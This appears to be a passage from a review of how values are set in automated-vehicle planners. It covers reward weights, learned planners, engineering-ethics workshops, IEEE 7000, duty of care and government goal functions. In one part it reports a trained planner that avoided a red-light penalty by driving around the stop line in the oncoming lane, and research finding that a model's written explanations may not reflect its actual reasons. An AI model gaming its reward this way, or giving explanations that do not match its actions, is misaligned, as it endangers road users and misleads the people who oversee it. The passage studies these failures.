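Engineers choose the weights, whatever the justification. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expects automated vehicles to increasingly use POMDPs. Roff argues from how these work that it seems absurd to place a moral obligation on the vehicle, but not absurd to question the engineers who chose its objectives. Thornton's equations make it easier to question the engineers' choices, since a critic can point to ζ and ask why it is not larger.

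Even a reward function with visible weights can fail to match what its designers want. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on automated vehicles that learn from rewards and examined ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare the score of a vehicle that stays parked with the score of one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score.

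Knox and colleagues also calculated the crash rate at which each function scores driving and staying parked equally. Even for the strictest of the nine functions, that rate was more than 4,600 times their estimate for a drunk teenage driver. The rates followed from the functions' weights, without anyone having proposed them. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the weights by trial and error until the vehicle drove acceptably.

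The same check works on Thornton's function with the illustrative weights used above. A parked vehicle scores zero. Suppose another vehicle drives 60 metres at 10 m/s and hits a pedestrian who steps out at the last moment. If the planner scores the vehicle's situation once a second, the vehicle gains 60 points for efficiency and loses 400 + η in the collision, so staying parked scores higher. If the planner does so ten times a second, the vehicle gains 600 points but loses the same amount in the collision, so staying parked scores higher only if η is above 200. The length of a time step therefore changes how much a collision counts against speed, even though it looks like a technical detail.

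The efficiency term, λv, involves another choice of this kind. Added up over a whole drive, it measures the distance covered, not the time saved, so a slow trip and a fast one over the same empty road score the same unless the planner gives less weight to later rewards. If it does, the discount rate determines how much a delay lowers the score.

Knox and colleagues also warn that a reward function gives no weight to anything it leaves out. Thornton's first iteration leaves out the drivers behind the vehicle. Knox and colleagues suggest stating rewards in a currency, which would give the weights a common unit, but someone would still have to decide what a minute of a pedestrian's time is worth.

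### Values in planners that learn from data

Thornton wrote out every part of her model by hand. Many newer planners are end-to-end neural networks that turn camera images directly into a path, and most of them learn by copying recorded human driving. Such a network contains no weight labelled "safety". Research from 2026 shows that engineers can still specify values while training a planner, but checking how the trained planner applies them is harder.

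Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) keep the weighted sum in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. They train a "teacher" network in simulated traffic with separate reward terms for collisions, comfort and other aims. They vary the weights on these terms at random and give them to the teacher as inputs, so that one network can drive cautiously or aggressively. Designers can read the teacher's reward weights, but a second network, which takes only images as input, learns by reproducing the teacher's paths and not from the rewards.

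In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) confirm that weights supplied as inputs affect the driving style of a planner trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The planner lost points for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16 per cent of the 110 traffic-light violations they inspected, the vehicle avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane.

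The planner also ran stop signs, for a reason that recalls Thornton's shared term. The map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so Sisask and colleagues treated them all as yield signs and did not penalise driving through them. In 62 per cent of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, there was no other vehicle to yield to. In 14 per cent, the vehicle failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The planner had roughly learned to yield when other vehicles were present, but it had learned no rule requiring it to stop at an empty junction.

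Some designers still set weights by trial and error. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) lets passengers choose between fast and comfortable driving, each with its own reward function, and it reports that the weights came from "empirical fine-tuning".

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, replace the weighted sum with an order of priority: safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. Their planner learns a separate estimate for each aim and uses a lower aim only to choose between actions that score about equally on the higher ones. In simulated junctions without traffic lights, at the highest traffic density, it completed 64 per cent of its drives, against 43 per cent for a comparable planner trained on a weighted sum. It still collided in 35 per cent of drives, so the result is evidence about the method,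 and the planner is not ready for the road.

The order of priority still requires numbers. Abouelazm and colleagues explain that with a strict order, a vehicle might give up significant progress for a negligible gain in clearance, and stay where it is. They therefore set a tolerance within which two actions count as equally safe. Halving the tolerance improved the results, but designers still have to choose its size, which determines how much safety the vehicle may give up for progress.

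A learned planner is difficult to inspect from outside because good scores can hide what it relies on. One common test compares a planner's path with the one a human drove. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites earlier research which found that removing the camera input left the scores almost unchanged, because the vehicle's own motion predicted most of the path. A planner could therefore do well on such a test without responding to a pedestrian at all.

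Some planners now produce a written explanation with each path, but an engineer cannot assume the explanation gives the actual reason for the path. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports experiments that altered the written reasoning of one such model, AutoVLA. On two sets of driving scenes, deleting the text or replacing it with filler changed the vehicle's actions more than most changes to what the text said about the driving situation did.

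Engineers could also leave the learned planner alone and check its proposals. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) argues that several human reasons apply at once and their importance depends on context, so they do not work as fixed values or isolated cost terms. Suryana adds a supervisory layer that works alongside an existing planner and scores possible paths against the reasons of the people involved. This challenges Thornton's three terms, but the layer also needs a function that balances the people against one another, so the problem of weighting moves into the layer, where engineers can inspect it.

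Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, tested a check of this kind. A vision-language model, which describes images in words, lists facts such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. A fixed rule then rejects or shortens any path that conflicts with them. Every intervention therefore has a stated reason, but the simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40 per cent of the cases where the check changed the path. The planner's score on a difficult benchmark rose from 41.2 to 43.6, but Jain and colleagues could not show that the facts caused the gain. Their list also omits the possibility that someone is standing unseen behind a van, to which Thornton's planner assigned an explicit probability.

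## What engineers did with the method, and who ranks the values

Thornton could apply the method to a speed controller partly because she had helped develop it. The separate question of whether engineers in industry could use the method had already come up in US policy.

In autumn 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, published its first policy on automated vehicles, which Gerdes had helped to develop. NHTSA asked developers for a voluntary letter explaining how they had met fifteen design requirements, including "ethical considerations". The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT AV Policy*, a fact sheet, describes this requirement as how developers program vehicles to handle "conflict dilemmas on the road".

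Consumer Reports (2016) called the policy's topics appropriate and said ethics was among those it had stressed before. Apple also supported the discussion. Some manufacturers and engineering organisations agreed with the request in principle, but objected that no engineering method existed for meeting it. A year later the regulator replaced the policy with NHTSA's *A Vision for Safety* and dropped the request, although some state transport departments and consumer groups wanted it back. Millar, Thornton and Gerdes, with co-authors at Stanford and Apple, set out to develop such a method and test it on engineers. *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles* (Millar, Paz and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

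### Sixteen participants and one crosswalk

Millar and colleagues developed their workshop through seven pilots between autumn 2017 and summer 2018, five with teams at a large technology firm and two with student and industry groups at Stanford. They then ran a single four-hour workshop as a study. Its 16 participants came from companies affiliated with Stanford's Center for Automotive Research, and most were engineers. They worked in groups of three or four, and the researchers separated people from the same company so that nobody would slip into a familiar role.

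Every group received the same problem. A vehicle is 100 feet from a crosswalk on a street with a 25 mph limit. A pedestrian standing at the edge has a 20 per cent probability of stepping out. The groups had to decide what the vehicle should do. They could consult curves for stopping distance and injury, and the California law on crosswalks.

The vehicle can easily stop. If it is driving at the limit, its speed is 11.2 m/s and the crosswalk is 30.5 m away, so it needs a deceleration of

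11.2²/(2 × 30.5) ≈ 2 m/s²

which is ordinary braking. But stopping and then accelerating at the same rate costs about 5.5 seconds, plus any time spent waiting, and the drivers behind lose time too. On the figures given, the pedestrian stays put four times out of five. The vehicle could hold its speed and watch the pedestrian, but not for long. At a firmer 3 m/s² it needs about 21 m to stop, which leaves less than a second before it has to start braking. Slowing to 15 mph would reduce that stopping distance to 7.5 m and save some of the time. The groups therefore had to decide how much delay was acceptable, and to whom, and no stopping-distance curve could settle that.

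The engineers worked without any guidance for the first 15 minutes so they could later compare their early ideas with their final ones. After a short presentation of the method, they started again. They had five minutes to list stakeholders, aiming for at least 20, and then added names from the other groups' lists. Each group picked three to five stakeholders and wrote down their goals, such as crossing the street, and their more abstract values, such as mobility. The group then described up to four value tensions by completing a sentence that named two values and explained why they conflict. In Millar and colleagues' example, the pedestrian's mobility conflicts with the passenger's because neither can have full mobility without delaying the other.

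The groups tried to resolve one of these tensions, then sketched and presented a solution. The solution could be a technical fix, a design principle, or a plan for consulting stakeholders.

The workbook named three ways to resolve a tension: tradeoff, compromise and dissolution. Compromise means the same as in the 2019 chapter, and dissolution is what the chapter calls reframing. Tradeoff corresponds to prioritizing, except that it sacrifices the other value instead of pursuing it within limits. The workbook's example of dissolution is a pedestrian bridge, which lets vehicles and pedestrians keep moving, though pedestrians have to climb it and some cannot.

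### What the participants reported

Two of the researchers independently coded the transcript of the closing discussion and then agreed on five themes. Participants thought they could use parts of the method at work. They valued considering a broad set of stakeholders and having the chance to talk to people from other disciplines. They said their designs were better justified than they would otherwise have been. The fifth theme was hesitation about tasks they found unclear or uncomfortable.

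The most useful comment for judging the method came from someone who had done stakeholder analysis before. In their experience, a team picks something that matters to one group and then "implicitly prioritize[s] one over the other". Considering the tensions in a separate step had made those choices explicit, as Gerdes, Thornton and Millar had hoped in 2019.

The hesitation also reflects difficulties with the method. One participant found stakeholders easy to list but their values very hard to name. Others wanted more examples of how a compromise differs from a tradeoff. One complained that "there was no logical process to narrow down the stakeholders" and said the group had worried about personal morals and bias when choosing whom to consider first.

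Millar and colleagues reply that they left this step open on purpose so that groups would not simply pick the obvious stakeholders. They add that practice in making uncomfortable but justified decisions could help engineers make them at work. That is reasonable as training, but a group that chooses three stakeholders out of twenty has already done much of the ranking. If the drivers behind the vehicle are not among the three, their delay will not appear in any tension. Thornton's first reward function also omitted it.

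Millar and colleagues conclude that the method appears to help engineers anticipate ethical issues, but the evidence is thin. The study had no control group, so another three hours of ordinary discussion might have helped as much. The stakeholder lists grew after the introduction, but by then the researchers were asking for at least 20 names, whereas in the opening exercise they had asked only for solutions. Nobody rated the solutions, and the paper does not describe them. The reported benefits come from what participants said in a group discussion led by one of the researchers, and nobody followed up to see whether participants used the method at work.

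The workshop also recruited only from industry, so engineers had to guess what a pedestrian values, although the 2019 chapter calls for much broader participation. One participant remarked that real stakeholders "might surprise you" and might also behave differently from what they say. The study shows that engineers can get through the steps in a morning and find them worthwhile, but it cannot show that the vehicles they later design will treat anyone better. Five years later, the researchers writing for AIhub still described automated systems as typically optimised for safety and efficiency, and not designed to account explicitly for value conflicts.

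### The missing ethical theory

The participants' complaint about choosing stakeholders resembles a criticism philosophers have made. Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2010 that value sensitive design has no method for "distinguishing genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Jacobs and Huldtgren develop the criticism in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (2018). Interviews can establish that people hold a value, but not that they should hold it or that it should outweigh another. A design team that treats stakeholders' wishes as the answer therefore confuses what people want with what ought to be done. For example, even if every driver on a street wants pedestrians to wait, it does not follow that they ought to.

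Borning and Muller, whose definition of "value" the 2019 chapter uses, argue that designers often leave their own values unstated and so claim more impartiality than they have. Jacobs and Huldtgren also take up this point, and want designers to name an ethical theory at the start and keep to it.

Jacobs and Huldtgren prefer a small set of principles for a particular field, such as the ones doctors use in medical ethics. These principles are more concrete than a grand theory and more general than individual cases. They think a grand theory would not help much, because "maximize utility" is too abstract to determine how fast to approach a crosswalk. Reasoning from one settled case to the next still needs a principle to explain why two cases are alike. Each principle creates an obligation that holds unless an equal or stronger one conflicts with it, and designers make it specific by stating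 who must do what, when and how. People who disagree about the foundations of ethics can often still agree on principles of this kind.

"Do not endanger others" might become "approach a half-hidden crosswalk slowly enough to stop", which is clearly better than a list of stakeholders' wishes. But "do not delay others without good reason" is also a plausible principle, and engineers still have to balance the two. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the objection that people balance such principles very differently. Their proposal would exclude bad reasons for a ranking and make the remaining ones public, but two careful teams could still choose different speeds.

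Millar and colleagues do not discuss Manders-Huits, but they say their method is meant to expose ethical issues early and prompt engineers to reason about them more carefully. It contains no "set of formulas used to answer ethical questions", and they do not want to turn engineers into philosophers. This answers the charge that the method fails to produce a ranking, because they never promised one, but it does not answer the worry about legitimacy. A company could follow every step, put its paying passengers first and document the decision impeccably. The record would help a critic object only if the critic could see it and someone had the authority to overrule the company. Himmelreich's view that such questions need a political answer applies here too.

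### The IEEE 7000 standard

One response is to build ethical theory into the engineering process. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, did this in standard 7000, published in 2021. A team using the standard describes how a system will be used and whom it will affect. It then looks for values by asking questions drawn from three ethical theories: what benefits and harms the system could cause, how it could affect people's character, and what duties it involves. The team ranks these values, turns them into requirements and tracks them through the design.

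For Thornton's crosswalk, the value might be pedestrian safety, the requirement that the vehicle can stop for someone who emerges from behind a parked van, and the specification a maximum speed of 3 m/s at a distance of 5 metres. Anyone who later questioned the 3 m/s limit could trace it back to the value. The workshop ends with a sketch and a pitch, well short of a specification like this.

The theories are most useful in the search for values. They make a team less likely to overlook one, which partly answers Manders-Huits's criticism, but three theories can lead to three different rankings. The organisation that builds the system still ranks the values, even when it consults others, so the standard improves the record of the ranking more than it changes who decides it.

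### Duty of care

In later work, Gerdes looks to the law for the ranking. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), he and engineers at Ford argue that the traffic code, court decisions and jury instructions form a social contract among road users. The duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others, is central to that contract. In their view, legislatures and courts have already set the balance between safety and mobility that society demands, and engineers should translate it into software.

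D'Amato and colleagues derive an order of priority from the law:

- The vehicle owes a duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one in order to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may break a traffic rule only when a collision is imminent, no lawful action would avoid it, obeying would cause greater harm, and nobody else's duty of care suffers.
- In all other cases it follows explicit traffic rules.
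- Where a rule calls for judgement, it should favour mobility, its own or other people's, as long as the risk is not unreasonable.

The exception for imminent collisions follows the necessity defence, in which a defendant admits breaking the law but shows there was no reasonable alternative. Courts have also read some rules flexibly. In *Leming v. Texas*, the court held that a driver may prudently leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed into it.

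If a pedestrian steps into a road with a double yellow line, too close for the vehicle to stop, the vehicle crosses the line if the oncoming lane is empty. If a car is coming, the vehicle stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian. It does not compare the likely injuries. This is the hardest part of the proposal to accept, because the people in the other car might escape serious injury in a crash at a speed that would kill a pedestrian. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes repeats his doubt that software can predict such outcomes and adds that people who are following the rules should not be drawn into a conflict they did not create.

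In everyday driving, this order puts explicit law above mobility. D'Amato and colleagues concede that human drivers sometimes save time by bending rules and that a strictly lawful vehicle may be slower. If a rule does nothing for safety, they want the developer to raise it with regulators, which gives the public more say than letting programmers choose which laws to follow. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that some in the industry disagree and think an automated vehicle should speed when the humans around it do. Vehicles from Waymo, where Gerdes now works, have passed double-parked trucks and rolled forward early at crosswalks. His principles would allow passing the truck where the code makes an exception for obstructions, but not rolling forward early where the code requires the vehicle to wait.

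These principles are harder to apply to the workshop's pedestrian. Nobody has stepped out, so no collision is imminent, the California rule on yielding to someone within the crosswalk does not yet apply, and only the duty of reasonable care applies. D'Amato and colleagues propose that engineers define a "duty of care envelope", the minimum distance to another road user that satisfies this duty, given how hard the vehicle can brake and what others might reasonably do. An engineer who counts on braking at 8 m/s² could let the vehicle hold 25 mph until it is about 8 m from the crosswalk, while counting on only 3 m/s² would mean slowing down from about 21 m. The engineer also has to judge whether a pedestrian might reasonably step out in front of a car.

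The law therefore ranks the values but often doesn't specify the amounts. Appeals courts could clarify them, but few traffic cases get that far, and a ruling binds only one state. Gerdes (2023), in *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, presents the remaining room for developers to differ as acceptable, and the choices at the workshop's crosswalk have to be made within it. Weights can also be used again here, because planners can handle rules that allow exceptions by adding penalties to a cost function, according to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025).

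Specialists still disagree about how far the law should decide how automated vehicles behave. In interviews reported in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), four experts described following traffic rules as a societal duty and a moral baseline. One wanted legal standards upheld even where local habits are unsafe, while another wanted vehicles to adapt their yielding to local norms. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, find that no framing yet coordinates the many principles for good driving, and propose one they call "drivership".

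Enforcement has moved towards Gerdes's position. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations*, since July 2026 California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company behind an automated vehicle that breaks a traffic rule, such as by making an illegal U-turn. The notices inform decisions about the company's permit. This gives companies a stronger reason to obey explicit rules, but it does little for a pedestrian when a vehicle passes lawfully but uncomfortably fast.

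### Goals set by governments

In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) doubt that existing traffic rules can do this, because the rules rely on human discretion. Their evidence comes from a consultation in which the Law Commission of England and Wales asked whether an automated vehicle should ever exceed the speed limit or mount the pavement. Of the 178 responses, some ruled out speeding entirely, while others would allow it briefly, for example to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived. A majority would let a vehicle mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision, but only about a third would let it do so to keep traffic moving.

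Reed and colleagues conclude that governments, rather than manufacturers or passengers, should settle such disagreements. Governments would define an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of what counts as good and bad behaviour, with road safety as its main aim. An international body would design the framework, and each country's transport ministry would set the values after public deliberation and tests in simulation. A minister would answer for the result and revise it as experience accumulated. Manufacturers could still give their vehicles different driving styles within those limits, but Reed and colleagues reject an "ethical knob" that would let passengers choose how far the vehicle protects them at other people's expense.

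This plan would also give vehicles more freedom to break rules than Gerdes's principles do. A vehicle could exceed the speed limit if the function showed that doing so lowered the overall risk. Reed and colleagues are wary of restricting the function to emergencies, since someone would have to define an emergency in advance. D'Amato and colleagues define one as a situation in which the planner predicts that another road user or object will enter a small zone around the vehicle. Their rule is easier to check afterwards, but Reed and colleagues' function could respond to dangers that develop more gradually.

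Of the proposals here, this one deals most directly with who should decide. Its weakness is that the function does not exist. Reed and colleagues say that ethicists, lawyers and legislators have not provided one, and they offer no example themselves. They report that a conference audience agreed unanimously in a poll that the software should put safety ahead of comfort and travel time. Agreeing on that order is easier than deciding how many seconds of delay a given reduction in risk is worth. A ministry would still have to decide this, because a vehicle that always put safety ahead of travel time would crawl past every pedestrian at the kerb.

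German law shows how a legislature might approach the task. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) examines the rules that made Germany the first country to regulate the approval of automated vehicles for its domestic market. A company seeking approval for an operating area must prove that its vehicle "neither negatively impacts road traffic safety or traffic flow" nor significantly endangers people beyond the usual risk of local traffic. Other passages require safety so absolutely that, taken literally, they would prohibit automated vehicles.

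The approval rule sets minimums for both safety and mobility, based on the traffic already on the road. It is a public decision, and it prevents a company from gaining speed by making other people less safe. But it does not specify how to divide any improvement beyond those minimums between safety and mobility. If better sensors let a vehicle detect a pedestrian sooner, the developer still chooses whether to use the extra time to lower the risk further or to approach the crosswalk faster.
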